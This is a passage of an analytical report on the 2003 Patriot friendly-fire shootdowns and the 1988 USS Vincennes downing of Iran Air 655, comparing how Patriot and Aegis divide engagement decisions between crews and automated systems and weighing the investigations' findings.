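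A Patriot battery in Jordan had seen similar tracks, but nobody warned the units in Kuwait. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal information paper from that September, confirms that Patriot sites did not share what they learned about such anomalies. The Army therefore had evidence that Patriot was less reliable in this theater than crews had been taught, but did not pass it on to many of the people who needed it.

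Riggs had left before the shootdown and reconstructed it from unnamed sources. They said the missile symbol on the battery's screen looked unlike any earlier false track. It showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery's own position. Operators could have opened a page of data showing whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. No published account gives the decision time in seconds.

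A few moments later, by the same account, the symbol for the other F/A-18 also changed to a missile on the screens of a battery about 100 miles to the south. That crew had orders to launch, but its officers held fire to look more closely at the flight data, and the jet survived. This suggests that a crew with enough time to read the data could recognize a false track. The second crew had more time because it was farther from the front, so the comparison does not prove that the first crew was careless.

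The next day, the display of the battery that had fired showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once, and the battery had lost contact with the command center. It had the authority to shoot but held fire, because the death had led its officers to distrust the system. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft, so holding fire was probably right. But if one had been a real missile, the same distrust could have led to deaths on the ground.

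This account comes from unnamed sources, and nobody can fully check it, because none of the battalion's data recorders was working. The official investigators also had no recordings from the battalion.

### What the investigators blamed, and whom they cleared

| Investigation | What it held responsible | What it concluded about individuals |
|---|---|---|
| RAF board (Tornado) | Eight contributory factors, in Patriot's criteria, rules, training, communications and IFF procedures, and in the jet's IFF, routing and instructions | The Patriot crew followed their rules; the navigator did not disable the IFF |
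| Central Command | Tornado: the jet's failed IFF. F/A-18C: mutually reinforcing errors at three posts and a breach of launch procedure | No negligence by the Tornado battery's crew; no disciplinary action in either shootdown |
| Army board (both shootdowns) | Training by rote drill and "blind faith in technology" | Recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18C case |
| Defense Science Board | Poor IFF, poor sharing of the air picture, and an operating protocol unsuited to this war | Blamed no individual in its public summary |
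| Army Research Laboratory | Automation designed without regard to the people supervising it, and crews' over-reliance on it | Traced the crews' failings to designers, testers, trainers and commanders |

The British and American accounts of the Tornado shootdown differ in emphasis, even though the investigators shared evidence. In the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command's officials mention only one fault, which was in the British transponder. The RAF board accepted that fault and added seven others, five of them on the Patriot side. The British minister's statement in Hansard (2004) says that "no single cause was to blame". Central Command's version is a news release and may leave out much of what its investigators found, but on its own it suggests that fixing the transponder would fix the problem.

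The RAF board did not rank its eight factors, but it worded its findings on some more firmly than others. It said that a Mode 4 reply "would have prevented" the engagement and that a delay would probably have led the software to reclassify the jet. It said only that the wider air picture and the Mode 1 codes would have improved the odds. The two factors with the clearest effect were therefore a hidden equipment fault and the speed of the shot. The speed was a matter of training. The board wrote that Patriot crews learn "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Hawley later quoted nearly the same words to describe Patriot's culture, but because they appear in the board's report, they do not depend on his memory or his interest in having been right.

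The RAF board called the crew "fully trained", while the Times called them inexperienced. Hawley quotes the Army board as calling the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". These descriptions are compatible, since a crew could qualify without learning to recognize false alarms, a skill the RAF board said training had neglected.

Other Army documents from 2003 support this conclusion. The U.S. Army information paper says that units' focus on passing a qualification exercise limited their ability to carry out their missions. It also says that crews knew very little about the data they loaded at startup, including where it came from and how it affected the battle. Crews who knew so little about the settings could not be expected to notice that the missile criteria were too broad for Iraq.

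According to a briefing by the Army's lessons-learned center, obtained by Government Executive, officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in tracking the wider air picture had "atrophied". This supports Hawley's view that the Army's focus on missiles weakened crews' other skills, though the briefing gives no measurements either. It recommends operating the system manually and not having batteries fight alone.

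The Defense Science Board put more weight on how Patriot identified friendly aircraft and shared tracks with other systems. It noted that Mode 4 had also performed poorly in many exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it properly. Coyle told Government Executive that joint tests had revealed communications problems in identifying friendly aircraft as far back as the early 1990s. The board also found that the armed forces tended to assume that Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar planes routinely exchanged and matched their tracks, but the links and software to do so did not exist, so a battery could be "very much alone".

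This complicates an explanation based only on over-trust, because even skeptical operators need a second source of information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no transponder reply from the aircraft, a display symbol that showed no uncertainty, and a radio relay. More doubt might have made the crew wait, and waiting might have prevented the shootdown, but doubt alone would not have identified the object.

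#### The proposed reprimand

The Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director in the F/A-18C case for failing to stop the engagement. It held that he had enough evidence to stop it after the missiles had launched. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called it an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. He argued that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do and what their commanders encouraged, in a branch that widely overrated the system's reliability.

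The evidence on timing favors Hawley. White radioed that he saw the missiles launch, and they destroyed his jet less than ten seconds later, according to interviews with his father cited by NBC News Clone. If that is right, the tactical director had less than ten seconds to realize that his order had fired the missiles, recognize the track as false and abort. The board's report is classified, so outsiders cannot see what evidence the board thought he should have used.

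Hawley's defense does not excuse everything, however. Central Command found that soldiers had broken launch procedure, and a director who does not know what mode his batteries are in lacks basic information. But commanders had introduced the standby arrangement within the previous ten days, and it made an ordinary order lethal. The reprimand seems not to have stood, since a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted". White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

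The Army Research Laboratory's assessment began in 2004, when Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, was worried about operators' "lack of vigilance" and asked how to keep them alert through long boredom before "one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and fall reading the boards' documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. They concluded that designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators. Hawley's article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) calls this "undisciplined automation" and traces the crews' shortcomings to decisions that others had made years earlier.

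That conclusion is plausible, but the assessment did not reinvestigate the shootdowns. Vane wanted to know how the branch had got into a position where the incidents were almost inevitable, so the team started from the boards' facts and built an explanation that fit them, without testing it against rival explanations.

Scott McCarthy's master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), reaches a similar view of the Tornado case using a different method, which treats an accident as a failure of control across a whole organization. McCarthy argues that investigators who trace a chain of events tend to stop when they find an operator to blame, even though the system's design or the organization's culture may have shaped what the operator did. But an analyst using his method can find a flaw at every level of almost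 any organization, so the method is better for listing things to fix than for showing which of them led to the accident.

### Did the crews show automation bias?

The Army Research Laboratory concluded that the crews had relied on the machine more than was warranted. Jovchevski and colleagues define over-reliance more strictly, requiring that evidence against the machine was available and that there was time to use it. It is much less certain that the incidents meet that definition.

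In the Tornado case, almost everything the crew could see agreed with the system's label. The object was descending toward them and did not answer the IFF query. The information that contradicted the label was on networks the battery could not reach. Training may have led the crew to trust the system too much in general, but the published record does not show that they ignored contrary evidence.

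The F/A-18C case comes closer. Riggs's sources say that the radars clearly showed friendly aircraft in the area, the speed data was available at the press of a button, and the unit had seen false tracks for weeks. On the other hand, three posts agreed, and the predicted impact point was the battery itself. The tactical director believed the track enough to ready the launchers, but the software fired before anyone there had decided to shoot, so nobody can know whether he would have believed it enough to fire.

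### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

Of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war, nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board was confident that eight of the nine missile engagements had succeeded and thought that the ninth probably had. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* claims that all nine succeeded. Those figures cover only the missiles that Patriot engaged. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* notes that the Army did not fully explain why the system failed to target several others.

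The 18% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 11 engagements. The standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 2% to 52%. The figure also measures only how often a Patriot shot was aimed at the wrong target. A pilot would care more about the risk per flight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down an aircraft on roughly one in every 20,500.

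That low risk per flight still produced two shootdowns in 30 days because there were so many opportunities for error. The Defense Science Board counted about 60 Patriot batteries, 40 of them American. The U.S. Army gives 41 American and 13 coalition batteries, which makes little difference here. If every battery could have seen every sortie once, there would have been 41,000 × 60, or about 2.5 million, chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. If each chance carries the same small probability p of a fatal mistake, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such mistake among N chances is:

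1 − (1 − p)^N

| Assumed chance of a fatal mistake per opportunity | Expected number of mistakes | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 24.6 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.5 | About 91% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.25 | About 22% |

The probabilities in the first column are invented, and the count of opportunities is rough. Batteries in eight countries did not all observe every flight, though a battery could observe one flight many times. The opportunities are also not fully independent. Even so, the table shows why the Defense Science Board thought that very unlikely failures could bring down friendly aircraft in this war. A test program with a few hundred flights would almost certainly have missed an error that happened once in a million opportunities.

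The same exposure is why the board thought Patriot's way of operating was wrong for this war. Patriot used a mostly automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, which a heavy missile attack would require. But there were only nine missile engagements among 41,000 friendly sorties, a ratio the board rounded to 4,000 to one. As with the classifier in the base-rate example, a system can perform well against missiles and still endanger other aircraft.

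The imbalance was worst for the anti-radiation missile label, which Patriot had given the Tornado before it was shot down. According to The Times, Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground forces during the war, so any such label on a supposed Iraqi missile was wrong. The only anti-radiation missile known to have hit a Patriot battery came from the American F-16.

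## How does an Aegis ship divide decisions between crew and machine?

Patriot crews in 2003 knew little about the settings they loaded at startup. On an Aegis ship, the people who will fight with the system write many of its settings themselves, as doctrine statements, and normally leave the statements that control weapons switched off.

Paul Scharre's *Army of None* gives the fullest public account of how an Aegis ship divides decisions between crew and machine. Scharre, a former soldier who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, visited the Navy's Aegis training center at Dahlgren, Virginia. Its commander, Captain Pete Galluch, explained the system and had sailors demonstrate it on a simulator. Galluch knew the subject well, having commanded an Aegis destroyer, but he was also presenting his own community to a visiting author.

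### Who writes a doctrine statement, and who activates it

A doctrine review board, made up of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis, begins work months before a deployment. It considers the expected missions and the intelligence on the region, then recommends a set of doctrine statements to the captain. A destroyer bound for the Persian Gulf may need different statements from one bound for the western Pacific, because Iranian and Chinese missiles differ.

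The board also has to know where the system performs badly. A military specification for ships' manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires a chapter on the combat system's capabilities and limitations, partly to help supervisors develop the ship's doctrine.

According to Calfee, a Navy lieutenant who interviewed Aegis trainers for his thesis, the conditions a crew sets depend on the type of statement. The crew sets ranges and bearings for a statement that sends IFF queries, and values such as altitude, speed and course for one that assigns identities. Crews typically use identity statements to pick out airliners, which fly predictably, so that sailors can spend their time on other contacts.

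Weapons statements come in three strengths, depending on how much they leave to the computer. The weakest, Semi-Auto, has the computer work out only part of the firing solution, the calculations needed to launch an interceptor at a track. Under Auto SM, a sailor decides whether to fire, while under Auto-Special the computer does. A crew can assign different strengths to different threats, such as Auto SM to aircraft and Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which may give less warning.

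The crew also groups statements into packages. One package might be for when there is time to examine each contact, and another for an attack large enough to overwhelm the operators. Galluch would set up the second package so that one button activates all of it. The crew has to check beforehand how the statements interact, because sensible statements can be dangerous in combination. If one statement labels tracks hostile and another fires at hostile tracks, the ship will fire at a track that the first statement labels hostile by mistake.

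When the ship arrives in the region, the crew disables the missiles and tests its weapons statements against the real surroundings to see whether anything there would trigger a shot in peacetime. The Patriot unit that had seen false missile tracks in Kuwait before the 2003 war discovered this kind of problem by accident rather than through a planned test. The Aegis test covers only the traffic that passes while it runs, which probably won't include a friendly jet with a failed transponder.

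Only the captain may activate a weapons statement. He or she can delegate that power in advance to the tactical action officer, who leads the watch team, but only in written orders. The combat systems coordinator enters the statements and switches them on and off.

Scharre argues that the automation on Aegis follows the captain's intent, whereas on Patriot it followed the intent of designers and testers. He overstates the difference, because Patriot soldiers also entered some of their system's criteria. The stronger contrast is that Aegis crews write and test their rules, and so have more reason to understand them.

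### One statement applied to three tracks

Suppose a captain expects cruise missiles from a coast to the northeast and approves an Auto-Special statement with five conditions. The statement and the tracks below are invented.

| Condition | Required by the statement | Cruise missile | Airliner | Friendly jet, transponder failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unknown, suspect or hostile | Unknown | Neutral | Unknown |
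| Speed | Above 500 knots | 600 | 450 | 520 |
| Altitude | Below 1,000 feet | 50 | 30,000 | 800 |
| Range | Within 15 nautical miles | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Bearing | 030° to 090° | 060° | 060° | 060° |
| Result | | System fires | System holds fire | System fires |

The radar first detects the missile at 18 nautical miles. At 600 knots, the missile covers 10 miles a minute, so it is 108 seconds from the ship. The system opens a track and, following an IFF statement, sends a query. It receives no reply, and the track stays unknown. The track already meets four of the conditions. At 15 miles, with 90 seconds left, it meets the fifth, and the computer launches an interceptor. If the launch takes five seconds, the missile is still about 14 miles away.

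The crew could also have done this by hand. In the demonstration at Dahlgren, a manual engagement took well under a minute, Semi-Auto took less than half as long, and Auto-Special took a few seconds. If the manual process takes 50 seconds, the interceptor launches when the incoming missile is nearly 7 miles away and 40 seconds from impact, which is uncomfortable but workable. If two missiles arrived together, a team that handled them one after the other would need 100 seconds but have only 90.

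Galluch reasoned the same way about automation. He thought manual control worked well against one or two threats, but less well when the same ten or twelve people were also directing fighters, fighting small boats and launching a helicopter. He was comfortable sailing for months with no weapons statement active, as long as he had some written, tested and ready. This is closer to calibrated trust than to distrust, because how much he would rely on the machine depended on the situation.

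The third track is a friendly jet that the captain never meant to shoot, but it fits every condition. Limiting the statement to hostile tracks would protect the jet, but the statement would then not cover the missile until a sailor or another statement labeled it hostile. The captain has to choose which error to risk before knowing which kind of track will appear.

### How the crew stops the system

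A crew can prevent or stop an automatic shot at several points. The combat systems coordinator can deactivate the statement, an operator can stop an engagement, and the crew can destroy a missile already in flight. A key-operated hardware control, the Fire Inhibit Switch, keeps voltage from reaching the missiles whenever the key is out or its light is red, whatever the software commands. The weapons are live once an officer turns the key and the light goes green.

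In the Dahlgren demonstration, the sailors activated Auto-Special but left the key at red. Galluch ordered it turned to green only after a simulated threat appeared, and the tactical action officer turned it back to red as soon as the missile launched. In a final run, they let the computer fire and then pressed a button to abort the missile. Scharre concluded that the sailors did not trust the automation at all.

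The key resembles the standby setting that Patriot commanders improvised in 2003. When an automatic statement is active and a matching track is on the screen, turning the key in effect fires the weapon, just as making a Patriot launcher ready did. The Aegis version is safer because the officer with the key works in the same room as the person who activates the statements, and the team has rehearsed the sequence. The Patriot tactical director gave his order to batteries elsewhere.

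The demonstration shows how the Navy wants crews to behave, but it is much weaker evidence of what they do in a fight. The sailors knew that a visitor was watching. They also faced only one simulated track at a time, which they had put on the screen themselves, so nobody had to work out what it was.

### How the combat information center identifies a contact

Identification is where the Aegis crew's size matters most. Calfee describes the following watch stations.

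| Watch station | Role in air defense |
|---|---|
| Radar systems controller | Operates the main radar; often detects a contact first |
| Electronic warfare control officer | Matches a contact's radar emissions to types of aircraft |
| Identification supervisor | Sends IFF queries, records the results, and radios questions and warnings to aircraft |
| Tactical information coordinator | Runs the data links that bring in tracks from other ships and aircraft |
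| Red Crown | Checks friendly aircraft leaving and returning to the carrier, and talks to them directly |
| Anti-air warfare coordinator | Directs the identification process and the friendly aircraft assigned to help |
| Tactical action officer | Leads the team and makes most of the major decisions |
| Combat systems coordinator | Enters and activates doctrine statements; deals with equipment faults |
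| Missile systems supervisor | Fires the missiles when authorized |

A cruiser in charge of air defense for a group of ships has two tactical action officers and two anti-air warfare coordinators. One of each serves the group, and the other two serve the ship. Counting both pairs, there are eleven positions in all.

Whoever detects a new contact alerts the room, and the other sailors turn to it when they finish what they are doing. Together they collect seven kinds of evidence: altitude, speed, course, point of origin, radar emissions, IFF replies and any answer to a radio call. The senior officers weigh this evidence and class the contact as friend, neutral, unknown, suspect or hostile. If they are unsure, they can order another radio call or send a fighter to look at the contact.

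Several of these cues can make up for an IFF failure. A jet with a dead transponder may still have a recognizable radar, a plausible point of origin and a pilot who answers Red Crown. IFF itself also has several modes. Airliners do not answer in Mode 4, but they do answer in Mode 3, which air traffic control uses, and they report their altitude in Mode C. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost none of these additional sources.

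However, a larger team does not guarantee independent opinions. The sailors read different sensors, but they share a track file and hear one another's reports, so an early mistake can influence everyone who looks at the track afterward. Aboard USS Vincennes in 1988, the captain and crew became convinced that an airliner was a fighter.

Officers' expectations also affect how they judge contacts. In the simulation that Calfee built from his interviews, raising the threat level makes the senior officers more likely to class a contact as suspect or hostile. This is reasonable when attacks are more likely, but if the warning behind the higher threat level is wrong, people will misjudge contacts much as a computer with the wrong settings would.

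### Who may fire, and command by negation

The captain is responsible for the ship's weapons but cannot approve every step. Much of the Navy uses command by negation, under which subordinates act within their commander's intent, keep the commander informed, and continue unless overruled. The principle suits ships that are far apart and may have little time to act. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control* describes a related principle in the Navy's plans for missile defense, centralized planning with decentralized execution, which lets commanders react when time is extremely short.

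In the combat information center, the group's anti-air warfare coordinator generally runs identification and repositions friendly aircraft, and the group's tactical action officer can override lower-level decisions. Firing usually requires a positive order. The coordinator needs the tactical action officer's permission to engage, and the missile systems supervisor waits for authorization before launching.

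Self-defense is an exception, as it was for Patriot crews, who could then fire without asking the Air Force. The ship's own tactical action officer may use weapons if an attack seems imminent. The U.S. Air Force describes the right of self-defense as inherent in all rules of engagement. A ship has more people than a Patriot crew to judge whether the threat is real, but they still depend on the track being right.

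Auto-Special resembles command by negation with a computer as the subordinate, since it proceeds unless someone objects. But a commander can ask a sailor for reasons, and a sailor may notice that an order no longer makes sense, while the computer only checks the conditions. The commander also has little time to veto if the whole engagement takes five seconds, which is a good reason to keep the key at red until someone has looked at the track.

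The person with authority to activate statements is also much more experienced than their counterpart in a Patriot battery. Galluch had 18 years of service and had served on three earlier Aegis ships when he took command of USS Ramage. According to Scharre, the person who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training. This comparison somewhat overstates the Navy's advantage, because the captain is not always in the room and may have delegated the decision to the tactical action officer on watch, whose experience then matters instead.

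### Training before a deployment

The Aegis Training and Readiness Center, which Galluch ran, trains the officers and enlisted sailors who qualify on the system. Its detachments in the Navy's ports train cruiser teams to direct air defense for a group of ships.

The Navy also divides air defense tasks by rank, and it expects more seniority of the person who classifies a contact than of the person who fires at it. Under its occupational standards for fire controlmen, who operate and maintain weapon systems, a petty officer third class, the lowest petty officer rank, analyzes air contacts and engages targets (U.S. Navy, 2023). A petty officer first class, two ranks higher, classifies contacts, and a chief sets priorities among them and writes preplanned responses.

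The U.S. Navy (2026) standards for operations specialists also require a petty officer third class, a junior sailor, to configure IFF equipment and the radar's automatic tracking. This work gives sailors a chance to learn how the sensors fail, though the standards do not show how well anyone does it.

Teams also have to practice together. Under an older edition of the Navy's *Surface Force Training Manual*, some exercises stayed valid for two years, while ships had to repeat others more often. Two years is a long time for a team skill, since sailors may have left the ship by then.

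Calfee thought the port training teams typically did outstanding work but had too little time. Sailors, ships and equipment interacted in so many ways that trainers could miss a team's weaknesses. Trainers also had to build scenarios from past experience, which is a poor guide to accidents that have not happened yet. Dmitry Filipoff is harsher in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4*, arguing that a culture of scripted training can hide a decline in technical competence, while frequent software updates force the Navy to keep retraining its people. The Army board made a similar complaint about Patriot drills.

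The Navy's main advantage may be everyday practice. Hawley told Scharre that Aegis crews use their system daily around the world and so get constant, objective feedback on their performance, while deployed Patriot crews mostly watch their screens. This is plausible for identifying aircraft, because a ship tracks real ones every day and can often find out what they were, but daily practice gives much less feedback on decisions to fire. Hawley is an Army psychologist describing another service, and he offers no measurements.

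### Does the Navy prefer human judgment?

Kahn and colleagues say that an Aegis ship does divide decisions between crew and machine. They point out that several qualified sailors help identify each track and can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. The captain's control over weapons statements supports their view. *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense*, from the Naval Postgraduate School, also supports it, arguing that air defense depends on human judgment because geography, weather and tactics vary so widely.

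Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, are more skeptical about air defense in general. They cataloged 28 systems worldwide and concluded that automation had moved operators from active control to passive supervision, leaving them a role that was "minimal but impossibly complex". They favor new international law on autonomous weapons, and their conclusion covers many systems besides Aegis. But they argue that the control people have when the weapon is used matters most, including whether they can scrutinize the machine's choice of target, which Scharre's account tends to obscure. A captain's careful work on a doctrine statement months earlier does not show whether today's track is the kind of object the captain had in mind.

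How far an Aegis crew meets that standard depends on the system's settings. The sailors do the work themselves when weapons statements are off, but they supervise the machine much as a Patriot crew does when Auto-Special is active and the key is at green. The Navy's preference for human judgment is therefore largely a preference about when to automate, and it is weakest in the large, fast attacks that the Navy built Aegis to defend against.

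Kahn and colleagues also rely on Howard's *Combat systems and weapons department management* (1991), the Navy manual that warned crews about faulty IFF equipment. The manual supports them only in part, because crews who were unsure of a contact but had no time to send aircraft to look at it still had to "assume that the contact is an enemy." An older Navy textbook, *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, had no such warning in its account of IFF. If an aircraft gave no reply or a wrong one, the ship had to assume it was an enemy and act.

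A second passage that Kahn and colleagues quote is also ambiguous. They take it as evidence that the Navy placed responsibility on its sailors, but its instruction to train "until actions become almost second nature" could equally describe a Patriot drill.

Doubting a sensor and being slow to fire are therefore different things. The first concerns how likely the contact is to be hostile, and the second how likely it must be before the crew shoots. Let p be the probability that it is hostile, A the number of people who die if the crew wrongly holds fire, and B the number who die if it wrongly shoots. If a hostile contact always hits the ship and an interceptor always stops it, holding fire costs p × A lives on average and shooting costs (1 − p) × B. Shooting then costs fewer lives when:

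p > B ÷ (A + B)

An Iraqi jet's missiles killed 37 sailors aboard USS Stark in 1987, so 37 is used here for A, the number of deaths if the ship holds fire and the contact attacks. If the contact is either an attacker or a friendly jet with two people aboard, shooting leads to fewer expected deaths once p, the probability that it is an attacker, exceeds about 5%. If the alternative is an airliner carrying 290, p must exceed about 89%. The calculation leaves out the law, the ship's mission and the chance that a missile misses, but it shows why a single rule for contacts that don't reply is dangerous. Even for two crews with the same doubts about their IFF equipment, firing on such a contact could be right for one and wrong for the other, depending on how many people would be aboard if it were not an attacker.

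## Why did USS Vincennes shoot down Iran Air Flight 655?

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an Iran Air Airbus that was climbing out of Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died, according to the Aviation Safety Network. The crew believed they were shooting at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward their ship, but the ship's computers had recorded an aircraft that climbed throughout its flight and sent no military code.

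The main account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). It contains the report of Rear Admiral William Fogarty and reviews by two of his superiors, General George Crist of Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Technicians used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the aircraft's path second by second and many of the operators' button presses. Investigators of the Patriot shootdowns had no comparable data for the F/A-18C.

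However, the tapes could not show what the captain and his two closest advisers did at their consoles. The crew also taped many radio circuits, but Fogarty's list of them does not include the internal circuit that carried the reports of descent. Fogarty was a staff officer at Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the ships in the Gulf, so he was not an outsider.

### Seven minutes

The United States was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq war. That morning the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw 13 Iranian gunboats near merchant ships. Vincennes went to help, and its helicopter crew reported fire from one group of boats. When two boats turned toward the American ships, Captain Will Rogers got permission to engage and opened fire at 10:13 local time. During the fight Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters.

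Flight 655 took off four minutes later from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. Crowe said it was 27 minutes late. Rochlin's *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* (1990) puts the delay at 18 minutes, probably because a second timetable in Fogarty's file lists the departure as 9:59 rather than 9:50.

Distances below are in nautical miles from the cruiser.

| Time | Recorded distance and altitude | What the crews did |
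|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, 900 feet | Vincennes detected the aircraft over the runway |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Vincennes sent its first warning, on the military distress frequency |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Vincennes sent its first warning on the civil frequency; the identification supervisor announced a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | An officer told the force commander in Bahrain that Vincennes would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away; another officer suggested it might be an airliner |
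| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers held fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | The frigate USS Sides sent the last civil warning; reports of descent began late in this minute |
| 10:24:05 | 12 miles, about 12,400 feet | Rogers turned the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first missile left the ship |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The missiles hit |

The gunfight continued the whole time. A gun jammed at 10:20, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its other gun to bear. The turn threw books and equipment around the combat information center. Rogers's display showed the gunboats. He learned of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and Crist estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make the decision.

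The crew fired the missiles manually rather than in an automatic mode. The officer coordinating the ship's air defense had to authorize the engagement at a console, and he pressed buttons out of sequence several times while the console kept prompting him to select a weapon.

The inquiry counted five warnings on the military frequency and four on the civil one. The Navy's briefing for ships entering the Gulf said that airliners would not answer on the military frequency. The civil warnings addressed an unknown or unidentified aircraft by its course and speed, so a pilot could easily fail to realize that they were meant for him. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing* reported that investigators from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, found only one request for identification that was specific to the flight. The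 U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* suggests that the pilot was listening to the approach controllers at Bandar Abbas and to air traffic control in Tehran, as a pilot normally would while climbing. ICAO (1989) found that the flight crew were properly qualified and found no sign that they were unfit to fly.

The crew of Vincennes could not listen to those controllers. The ship had one radio for civil frequencies, which the crew kept on the distress channel, and retuning it could take an hour. They therefore missed the pilot's routine position report at about 10:24, which would have identified his aircraft.

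### What the computers recorded and what the crew reported

| | Ship's recordings | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing from takeoff to impact | Descending from about 11,000 feet; 6,000 to 8,000 feet at launch in several accounts |
| Speed | Rising gradually to about 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| IFF | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
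| Position | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles from its center | Off the path airliners usually flew, and maneuvering to attack |

The Pentagon's first public account repeated several of the crew's errors. Crowe told reporters that the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

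#### The military code

Military and civil aircraft both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. American intelligence linked Mode II code 1100 with Iranian F-14s, so a reply with that code would have been strong evidence that the track was an F-14. The Airbus had no Mode II equipment.

The most likely explanation is how the identification supervisor's console worked. When he selected, or "hooked", a track and sent it an IFF query, the console accepted replies only from a small area called the range gate. The hooked aircraft's symbol moved with the aircraft, but the range gate stayed where it was until he moved it by hand.

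The supervisor hooked Flight 655, selecting its track on his console, as it left the runway and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds. The Airbus flew toward the ship, but the gate, the area from which the system accepted identification replies, stayed near Bandar Abbas. A military aircraft parked there could have answered the ship's identification query, and its reply would have appeared on the supervisor's console as if it came from Flight 655. The airfield was a long way off for such a signal, but a layer of air near the sea surface was trapping radio waves that day and carrying them unusually far.

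The main Aegis computers sent their own IFF queries and tied each reply to a track. They recorded only Mode III replies from Flight 655. The supervisor's console was a separate indicator whose readings did not always reach the main track file. The crew believed the console, although it was less reliable than the main computers.

The crew also had a chance to correct the mistake. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who managed the shared tracks, said he queried the aircraft again after the Mode II report and got only Mode III. But within the same minute, another operator labeled the track "F-14" on the large screen.

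#### The descent

Rogers received correct altitudes until about 10:23:45. The tactical information coordinator then began reporting that the aircraft was descending, and repeated this whenever there was a gap on the circuit. Crist thought the coordinator could not have been reading his display, which showed the altitude steadily increasing. Three other people supported the coordinator, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently.

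Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have read out only distances, which others took for altitudes, or might have confused the two numbers on his display. Either mistake would have made the aircraft seem to be descending, because the distance to an approaching aircraft falls. Some witnesses may also have recalled altitudes from later in the event. One supervisor remembered 7,800 feet, which the Airbus passed through 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

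Anyone who had listened to all of the crew's own radio warnings would have known that the aircraft was climbing. The sailors who sent them read out its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000.

The displays made it hard to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The four large screens that the senior officers used could not show live altitude. An operator could select a track and see its altitude on a small readout, but only as a single number. The operator had to remember that number and compare it with a later one, during a gunfight. The large screens did show the label "F-14", so officers who looked up saw the crew's mistaken identification but not the radar measurement that might have made them question it.

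#### The changed track number

Vincennes first reported the Airbus to other ships as track 4474. USS Sides reported the same aircraft as track 4131, and Vincennes's system adopted that number about a minute after takeoff. Three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away.

Anyone on Vincennes who asked for the old number at that point would have received data on the wrong aircraft. One console operator did hook the old number, 4474, for five seconds at 10:22. The aircraft then assigned that number was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 that the crew later reported for the Airbus. Fogarty concluded that the data link had not mixed up the two tracks, but a person could still have used the old number. The similar speeds suggest that someone did, but they don't prove it, because the other aircraft was at 11,900 feet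 and the published record does not show whether it was descending.

#### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Aegis correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing after takeoff. Kahn and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology write that the system worked correctly and also identified the aircraft as civilian, but Aegis could not recognize types of aircraft. Crowe wrote that the Navy had never advertised it as able to do so and that the decision was "still a matter for human judgment".

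Aegis recorded a Mode III transponder reply and a flight path that fit an airliner, but Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed civil routes. Until the crew labeled the track an F-14, its official identity was "unknown assumed enemy". Even a crew that accepted all the recorded data would still have had to infer that the aircraft was an airliner.

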